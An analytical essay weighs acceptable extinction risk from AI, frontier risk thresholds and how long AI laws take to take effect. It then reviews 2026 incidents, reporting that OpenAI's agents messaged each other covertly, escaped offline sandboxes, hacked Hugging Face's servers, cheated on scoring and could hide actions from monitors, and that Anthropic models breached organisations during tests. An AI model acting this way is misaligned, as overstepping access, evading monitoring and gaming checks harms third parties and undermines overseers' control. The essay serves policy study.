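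Counting only extinction leaves out smaller disasters. An event that kills a million people may be much more likely than extinction, and its expected deaths belong in the total. Another commenter tried to include such events by assuming that AI disasters vary in size as wars do, and got 67.6 million expected deaths from a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction. That figure can't be right, because the calculation implies that every model release kills at least 25 million people.

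### Releasing now or releasing later

People also die while they wait for useful technology. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually prevent most of those deaths, a long delay could lead to more deaths than accepting a fairly large risk of extinction.

The LessWrong post *guys i might be an e acc* makes a rough calculation of this kind. ("e/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, which favours faster AI.) The post assumes that human-level AI will arrive in 40 years and either end ordinary deaths or, with a 10% probability, kill everyone. By then 2.4 billion people will have died, and a 10% chance of killing eight billion adds 800 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.2 billion. A ten-year pause that halved the risk to 5% would bring 3 billion ordinary deaths and 400 million expected deaths from AI, or 3.4 billion in total, so on these assumptions the pause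 would do slightly more harm than good.

A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to break even. That figure depends mostly on the assumption that AI will end ordinary death. If AI prevented only half of ordinary deaths, a reduction of 3.75 points would be enough, and the pause in the example would do more good than harm.

For the next model, the useful comparison is between releasing it now and releasing it somewhat later with better safeguards. A delay of t years saves lives on balance if

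(p_now − p_later) × 8 billion > 60 million × t × s

where p_now and p_later are the risks of extinction with and without the early release, and s is the share of all deaths during the delay that an earlier release would have prevented. Suppose six months of extra safety work halves the risk.

| Risk if released now | Expected lives saved by waiting | Share of deaths AI must prevent for waiting to cost more |
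|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16 million | 53% |
| 0.04% | 1.6 million | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in a million | 4,000 | 0.013% |

One new model is very unlikely to prevent half the world's deaths within six months, so the delay is clearly worthwhile if the risk is 0.4%. If the risk is 1 in a million, even modest medical benefits would outweigh it. Probabilities between these are harder to judge, particularly if delaying one model also delays every later one, including the models that might cure the major diseases. Delay is also only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. The risk may not fall at all if the developer just waits for six months, or if a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

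AI might also reduce other existential risks. Miller cited estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If those are right, a model that lowered the pandemic risk by one hundredth of its value would remove a risk of 1 in 3,000, more than three times Miller's limit. Miller said he would accept more risk from AI if someone had a concrete plan for using it to reduce these dangers, but he expected it to increase them first. Another forum member thought Ord's figures were far too high and put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. On that view, AI has almost no existential risk to remove, so this is not a reason to accept its dangers.

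### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has weighed wealth and longer lives against extinction more formally. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction every year. Society decides how many years to use it before switching it off for good, and keeps the income it has reached. It should continue as long as

g > δ × v

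where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10.

The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years, and society should stop then. People would be 55 times as rich, and the accumulated chance of extinction would be 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%. The acceptable risk therefore varies about eightfold with the assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, which nobody can measure at 55 times today's income.

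Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes do, because an extra year of life keeps its value even when people are already rich. When Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, even the more cautious society accepts a one-off extinction risk of about 25%.

These numbers are limits on the risk from the whole transition to advanced AI, not from the next AI model alone, and they are based on enormous benefits that a single release would not bring. The model used to calculate them also gives weight only to the lives of the people in it, so anyone who cares about later generations would accept less risk. Miller suspected that the results would depend a lot on how heavily that model discounts the future.

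Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* can justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, but it only allows a choice between using AI and switching it off. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) considers paying to make AI safer. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to reduce a risk of death from Covid-19 of roughly 0.3%. Under most of the assumptions he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. He concludes that risks much smaller than one in three are still worth a great deal of money to avoid.

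### Risking everyone without asking

An expected-value calculation adds everyone's lives into one total and leaves out whether the people at risk consented. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), starts with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is beginning to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. The driver asks the passenger for permission, which any sane passenger would refuse.

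Häggström compares this with the decision facing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, just before the release of GPT-5. The possible benefit was much greater than the driver's five minutes, but far more lives were at risk. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability. The driver had also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks all three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. He includes the higher stakes because he thinks the possible harm was even greater than the possible benefit.

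He finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists judged ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. OpenAI similarly reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research. Both projects went ahead. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists, since the report he quotes dates from 1946, a year after the first test.

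Consent is hard to apply to a whole planet. A patient can refuse treatment, but if each of eight billion people could veto a new technology, there would be no new technology. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a right to opt out isn't informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical idea doesn't fit and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is more workable, though an American election would represent only about 4% of the people at risk. A delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives, but the danger they face already exists, whereas releasing the model creates a new one. Ordinary safety regulation already seems to give some weight to consent, since HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

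The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest total chance of extinction from continued AI development that a person would accept. He gave his own as 2%, because he thought AI's help against other dangers justified that much risk. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he puts the current risk well into double digits and holds that developers must show the risk is small before release.

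He also warns against applying such a number to each model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases, which would take less than five years at one every seven weeks. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 30 generations would require a limit of about 0.07% for each.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If enough lives are at stake, an expected-value calculation can rule out almost any action. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He thinks the chance is greater than 10^-30, but people still cross streets.

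Counting future people makes the problem worse. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated that 10^16 people might yet live on Earth. A 1-in-a-million risk of extinction then means 10 billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if we count only people alive today. Bostrom's higher estimates, which include people on other planets, give trillions of expected deaths even if the probability of extinction is 10^-30. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration.

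Häggström therefore doesn't claim that 8,000 expected deaths alone would make a release wrong, though he gives the figure "very serious weight". He also considers arguments about distant generations unnecessary, since the people alive now have enough to lose.

The calculation can also support both sides when the probabilities are very small. If a 10^-30 chance that a model will end humanity is a reason to withhold it, a 10^-30 chance that it will prevent extinction from some other cause is an equally good reason to release it. Nobody can tell which of two such probabilities is larger, so ignoring both is reasonable.

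This objection is weak at the probabilities people defend for AI. The lowest long-run forecast, from the superforecasters (forecasting specialists with strong track records) in the 2022 tournament, averages 0.0016% per generation, which is still 128,000 expected deaths. People routinely insure against risks between 0.01% and 1%, and regulators routinely control them.

### Thresholds proposed for frontier AI

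At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is easy to check early but predicts danger poorly. A capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, is more closely tied to danger, and evaluators can test for it. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. An example could be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

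One recommended approach is to start with a risk threshold and work backwards. The company or regulator maps the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold, and makes that level the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on capability tests, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

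Setting the acceptable level of risk beforehand makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it later measures, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, so that no single person controls the final number. They want regulators to eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since regulators have the most legitimacy, but they don't propose a figure.

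Later reviews found that few companies had followed this advice. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, no AI developer had explicitly set its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" and set no maximum probability.

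Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the extra danger compared with some baseline. This makes sense if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that the total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. It found that different companies use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the permitted risk nearly doubles after seven models, or in about a year at the rate new models have recently taken the lead.

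The public has had little part in deciding what probability is small enough to ignore. HSE received more than 150 responses when it consulted on its framework, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends involving the public alongside cost-benefit analysis. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public deliberate on acceptable failure rates for AI, and that standards bodies turn those rates into tests a system must pass before use. This would be easier for failures frequent enough to count, such as those of medical software, than for extinction.

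The European Union has gone further than most by getting companies to write down their criteria. Companies can sign its 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories promise to state how they will decide whether a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, is acceptable. They must then judge each model by those criteria before deciding whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), often requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

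CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but have to define measurable tiers of capability in advance so that they can't relax their standards just before a release. This procedure doesn't determine where the limit should be, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

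## Working out how early a rule must be started

A government that has decided how much risk it will accept still needs a rule in force before any model exceeds that level. In the 2023 debate over a pause, David Manheim argued that lawmakers were already behind schedule. He wrote that even a bill passed the day after it was proposed would probably take effect months or years later, and court challenges could delay it further. Treaties take even longer by his account, since countries need a decade or more to convene a climate treaty, and nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to begin and three or four more to finish. Manheim had proposed a pause starting in two years and lasting until there was a treaty, and he thought even this was late.

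Manheim was arguing with a participant who preferred a conditional pause and seemed to expect the danger later. He replied that lawmakers should start now, because they would have time to finish a rule if the danger was some years off and were already late if it was closer. The other participant agreed about starting at once, since a conditional pause also takes time to set up, and objected only to a blanket ban on very large models in the meantime.

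Manheim's reasoning doesn't cover a danger that is decades away, since lawmakers could then learn more before writing a rule. In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the difficulty of choosing when to regulate. His best-known version, quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he thought that people can change a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that once they can see the harms, control has become costly and slow.

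Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes several ways around it. He advised people to keep more than one technical option open, to limit how entrenched a technology becomes, and to prefer decisions they can easily correct. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could prevent big mistakes before anyone understood the new technology in detail. On this view, lawmakers don't have to predict exactly what a future model will do before they start regulating, but they should write rules that are easy to amend.

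### The lead time of four laws

Manheim's argument amounts to a subtraction:

latest safe start = date of danger − (drafting + passage + delay before the rule takes effect + hiring)

The sum in brackets is the regulatory lead time. Its parts can overlap, so if an agency hires inspectors while developers prepare for the new rule, only the hiring that continues past the effective date adds to the total. The date of danger is the day a model can first cause the harm, which may come months before its release.

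The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and EU lawmakers "scrambled" to cover them in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. The Act became law in June 2024 and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Third Way, another think tank, puts the threshold for these duties at 10^25 computing operations in training, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

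The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of them have little to do with catastrophes, but the postponement shows that rules can be delayed even after a law has passed.

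California's SB 53 was much quicker. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its signature to 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

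New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to write safety protocols for severe risks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December. She had until the end of the year to act and used the time to negotiate changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that an amendment in March 2026 narrowed the group of developers covered and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027.

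Illinois's SB 315 has the strictest checks of the three state laws. It imposes duties similar to California's and New York's, and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Large developers must file a statement of ownership from 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework don't start until 1 January 2028.

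| Law | Counted from | Signed or enacted | Duties enforceable from | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, proposal | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021, proposal | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025, introduction | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
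| New York RAISE Act | June 2025, final vote | December 2025 | January 2027 | 19 months |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | February 2026, first bill of the same name | July 2026 | January 2028 | 23 months |

The New York figure leaves out the time before the vote, and California's is also too short if it is meant to cover the whole effort. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an official California State Assembly analysis, he then convened a working group, and SB 53 was meant to put the group's June 2025 report into practice. An even earlier bill, which only stated an intention to legislate, was under discussion in September 2023. Counted from then, California took about 27 months.

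For Illinois, the table starts with SB 3312, which a senator introduced in February 2026 under the title SB 315 now has. SB 315's official introduction date would make the process look too slow, because the bill started in January 2025 as a change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Senate later replaced the whole text.

### Where the months go

Voting takes little of the lead time. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly finished its work on the bill eight days later. New York's amendment took 11 weeks from introduction to signature because the governor and legislative leaders had already negotiated the changes.

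In Illinois, about 5 of the 23 months passed before the governor signed the bill, and lawmakers chose to delay the rule for the other 18. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that they moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was going through. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, says the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed even longer, with audits starting only in 2030, but legislators later dropped the audits.

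Lawmakers could shorten these delays if they thought the danger was close. Large developers already publish safety frameworks, so they hardly need 18 months to prepare one. Audits would be harder to speed up, because few people outside the companies have assessed a frontier developer before, and a rushed audit by unqualified people might be worse than none if it reassured people.

Mild laws also seem to pass faster than strict ones. CSIS found that the states' heaviest proposals had failed, while moderate ones that resemble what companies already do had become law. It also found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included the shutdown requirement that had been in SB 1047. SB 53's 12 months are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to give a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model. (Four laws are a small sample, and the EU also had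 to get agreement among 27 countries.)

A rule may take effect before anyone can enforce it. In the EU, companies had duties for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. Illinois gave the job to its emergency management agency, which must review incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk. Large developers share the cost, and their first fees are due in 2027, so the agency will have some money for hiring before the audits begin. The Senate's text requires the agency to report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law by January 2029. If the agency found a serious gap and lawmakers took another 23 months to close it, the corrected rule would take effect in December 2030.

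### From a date of danger to a starting date

The table below applies three of these lead times to three invented dates of danger.

| Danger begins | 12 months (California) | 23 months (Illinois) | 63 months (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | January 2027 | February 2026 | October 2022 |
| January 2030 | January 2029 | February 2028 | October 2024 |
| January 2035 | January 2034 | February 2033 | October 2029 |

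In November 2026, Paul Christiano was worried about a period that includes January 2028. If he is right, only a law introduced by January 2027 that took effect as quickly as California's would be in force in time. If the danger begins in 2035, lawmakers have years to spare even at the EU's pace, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

Nobody knows when a dangerous model will arrive, and a rule timed to take effect on the best-guess date will be too late about half the time. Suppose a lawmaker thinks a dangerous model is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years, and a law takes two years to put in place. If she starts now, there is a 20% chance that the model arrives before the law, and each year she waits adds ten percentage points. If she waits three years, so that the law takes effect at her middle estimate of five years, the chance is 50%.

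How early she should start therefore depends on how bad the consequences of being late would be. If the rule prevents small, repairable harms, a 50% chance of being late may be acceptable. If it is meant to prevent a catastrophe, she should plan for a date near the early end of her range. The lead time is also uncertain, since a governor may veto the bill or a court may suspend the law.

### What models gain during the delay

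One current US bill would delay most of its duties by 18 months, which is short compared with the EU's five years. But over 18 months, models' time horizon grows about 7 times if it doubles every 196 days, 23 times if it doubles every four months and 71 times if it doubles every 89 days. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach about two working weeks, seven working weeks or five months. Legislators may therefore write a rule with today's models in mind and first enforce it on models that can complete much longer projects.

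The growth figures are best read as a measure of how far out of date the evidence behind a rule may be by the time the rule applies. A horizon 71 times as long does not make a model 71 times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a model that can maintain accounting software alone for a month may still offer no new information about viruses. An attacker also needs money, equipment and access, none of which grows with the horizon. Defenders get better models too, and can use them to fix flaws before criminals find them. But a model can also become more dangerous while its horizon stays the same, for example if someone removes its safeguards.

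The same arithmetic can be run backwards, to find how far below the dangerous level models must still be when drafting starts. If the dangerous horizon is T, the lead time is L and the doubling time is d, drafting has to begin by the time the best models reach

T / 2^(L/d)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

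| Lead time | Doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 275 hours | 125 hours | 58 hours |
| 23 months | 85 hours | 19 hours | 4 hours |
| 63 months | 1 hour | 1 minute | 1 second |

At the four-month rate, work on a law as slow as Illinois's would have to begin when the best model could manage 19-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached that level in the spring of 2026. The bottom row should not be taken literally, because no growth rate is likely to hold for five years. But it does show why a legislature with a five-year process can't wait for models to look dangerous. It would have to start when the best model could manage only one-minute tasks, and nobody would think a law was urgent then.

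These figures also bear on whether regulation can wait for a clear warning. In the middle column, a 23-month process would have to start at about the time METR's measurements stop being reliable. A lawmaker who waits for a precise measurement of a 100-hour model might get one if METR builds longer tasks in time, but would then have only about 13 months left for the 23-month process.

### When a late rule cannot repair the damage

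A delay matters less if the rule can still undo the harm. A factory can fit a filter two years late, and the air will gradually clear. With AI, some of the harm done before a rule takes effect may be permanent.

The case for an early rule is clearest for a model's weights (its trained parameters). If thieves copy them or a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and people with modest skill can train away its refusals. A law passed afterward can't recall the copies, though it can punish the company. Almost every framework that CSIS compared requires developers to protect weights. A stolen model becomes outdated, and after two years defenders may have fixed most of the software flaws it could exploit, but its advice on making a virus would stay useful for longer.

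Internal use can do lasting damage as well. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, defined as making it available to a third party. The requirement for internal use is lighter, and developers send the agency a summary of any assessment of its risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In three months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 70%. If a company has already used a model to design its successors when stricter rules arrive, it keeps the research results even if it switches that model off. An agent that escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may also do damage before anyone has reported anything.

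Dependence builds up more slowly. Collingridge's second difficulty was that people organise their work around a technology and then defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes constituencies that have "accreted around the technology" and obstruct effective control. Once hospitals, banks and software companies run on a model, a regulator who orders it shut down will cause immediate harm to prevent harm that is uncertain. Customers can move to another model if they have time, so dependence can be reversed in a way that a leak cannot, but it makes a strong rule harder to pass each year.

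New York may be an early example of such resistance. The bill's Senate sponsor said it became law despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* reports that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Lobbying may not be the only reason, because the changes also brought the law closer to California's.

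### Faster powers

The best objection to the "too late" argument is that it applies only to new laws. Governments also have emergency powers, existing statutes and executive orders, and can use some of them within days or weeks. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. If officials can stop a dangerous model in a week, they may be able to protect the public while a new law takes two years to pass.

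This objection refutes the claim that nothing can happen before a new law takes effect. It also fits Manheim's expectation that frightened governments would move faster than usual, as vaccine makers did during Covid-19. But officials can act quickly only because legislators have already done the slow work of passing a statute. An export-control order, for example, depends on an export-control statute. If no existing statute covers the danger, the government has to rely on persuasion or pass a new law.

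Existing powers may also be poorly suited to this risk. Limiting who can use a model does not stop its developer from running it in the United States, where a loss of control could start. The executive order that followed Mythos took about two months and created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. A president can withdraw an order as quickly as he issued it, or decline to act at all.

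An emergency power is useful only if officials know when to use it. Its lead time is the time to notice the danger plus the time to decide and give the order. Incident reports, protected whistleblowers and independent auditors would shorten the time to notice the danger, but each takes months or years to set up. A government that intends to rely on emergency powers therefore has a reason to start early on the laws that would provide this information. Brookings describes the idea behind SB 53 as using disclosure to build the information that later AI policy will need.

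The government may need a new statute before it can stop a model. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but that none has become law.

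## How quickly companies and governments reacted to dangerous models

People who think regulation can wait usually assume that someone will notice a dangerous model in time, while some of their critics assume that nobody will be able to act once such a model exists. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of both assumptions. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, a leading company twice paused training, and the US government forced two models off the market. Most of these events have exact dates, so the delays are easy to measure.

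### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the behaviour behind the attack began in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking others for a missing file. These agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some had also reached the internet from tasks that were meant to be offline, and an internal team noticed around then.

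On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers handling the crash either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant.

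The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories and some other internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. While cleaning up, OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so after the attack, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

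| Event | Date | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 46 before |
| Staff decide an alert does not require stopping the test | 27 June | 14 before |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 after |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | 9 after |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 10 after |
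| OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 25 July | 14 after |

OpenAI reacted quickly to the 19 July alert and began stopping the hacking tests the same day. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so stopping the tests could only reduce the damage to OpenAI's own network. The longer delay came before the attack, when staff saw several signs of trouble but did not understand them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

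METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and thought the roughly 700 agents that joined in were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI explained that most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but expected the program to check how they had got it too. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved.

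OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May warnings and the 27 June decision, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the most important failures to react.

### Breaches that came to light months later

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, perhaps because a technology company watches its servers closely. Other cases took much longer. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government didn't receive a report about it until 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of that delay passed before anyone noticed.

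Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports. Three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and a malicious software package from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed for 91 to 120 days. The company's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so news of the Hugging Face attack may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

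After July, OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent trying a password that someone had left online. But if OpenAI had to search old records to find many of them, either its monitoring had missed them or nobody had acted on what it found at the time.

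The known delays probably also understate how long detection takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face and that smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

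Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to both the attack and early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, on 5 February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the classification.

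OpenAI released Astra anyway, starting two days later. It reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Reaching the highest danger level therefore led to restricted access rather than a halt. These restrictions may be enough to prevent misuse by the public, but they don't address what a model might do inside OpenAI, where the July attack started.

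The move from "High" to "Critical" took 208 days. If lawmakers had started work after the February announcement and taken 12 months, as California did with SB 53, their law would have taken effect in February 2027, five months after the first "Critical" model. The actual time between the two capability levels may have been different, since OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution.

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed the pause was still in effect.

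OpenAI reacted far faster in September than in May and June, when agents had unauthorised internet access for weeks before the company understood what was happening. In September the pause began on the day of the incident. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and it fixed several previously unknown flaws that they found. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

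However, OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

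OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company noticing a danger early. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the public release it had planned for October because a test found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. The restraint may not have lasted long, since Zvi was soon writing about a GPT-6.2 Astra.

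OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot adequately protect against unacceptable risks, and cites the August pause as proof that the promise is sincere. The pause did delay the company's work, but nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise or check which risks it counts as unacceptable.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's fastest action came a month before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department can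 use such a letter to require an export licence from a single company without first writing a general rule.

The US export-control order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with finding software flaws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls in this way.

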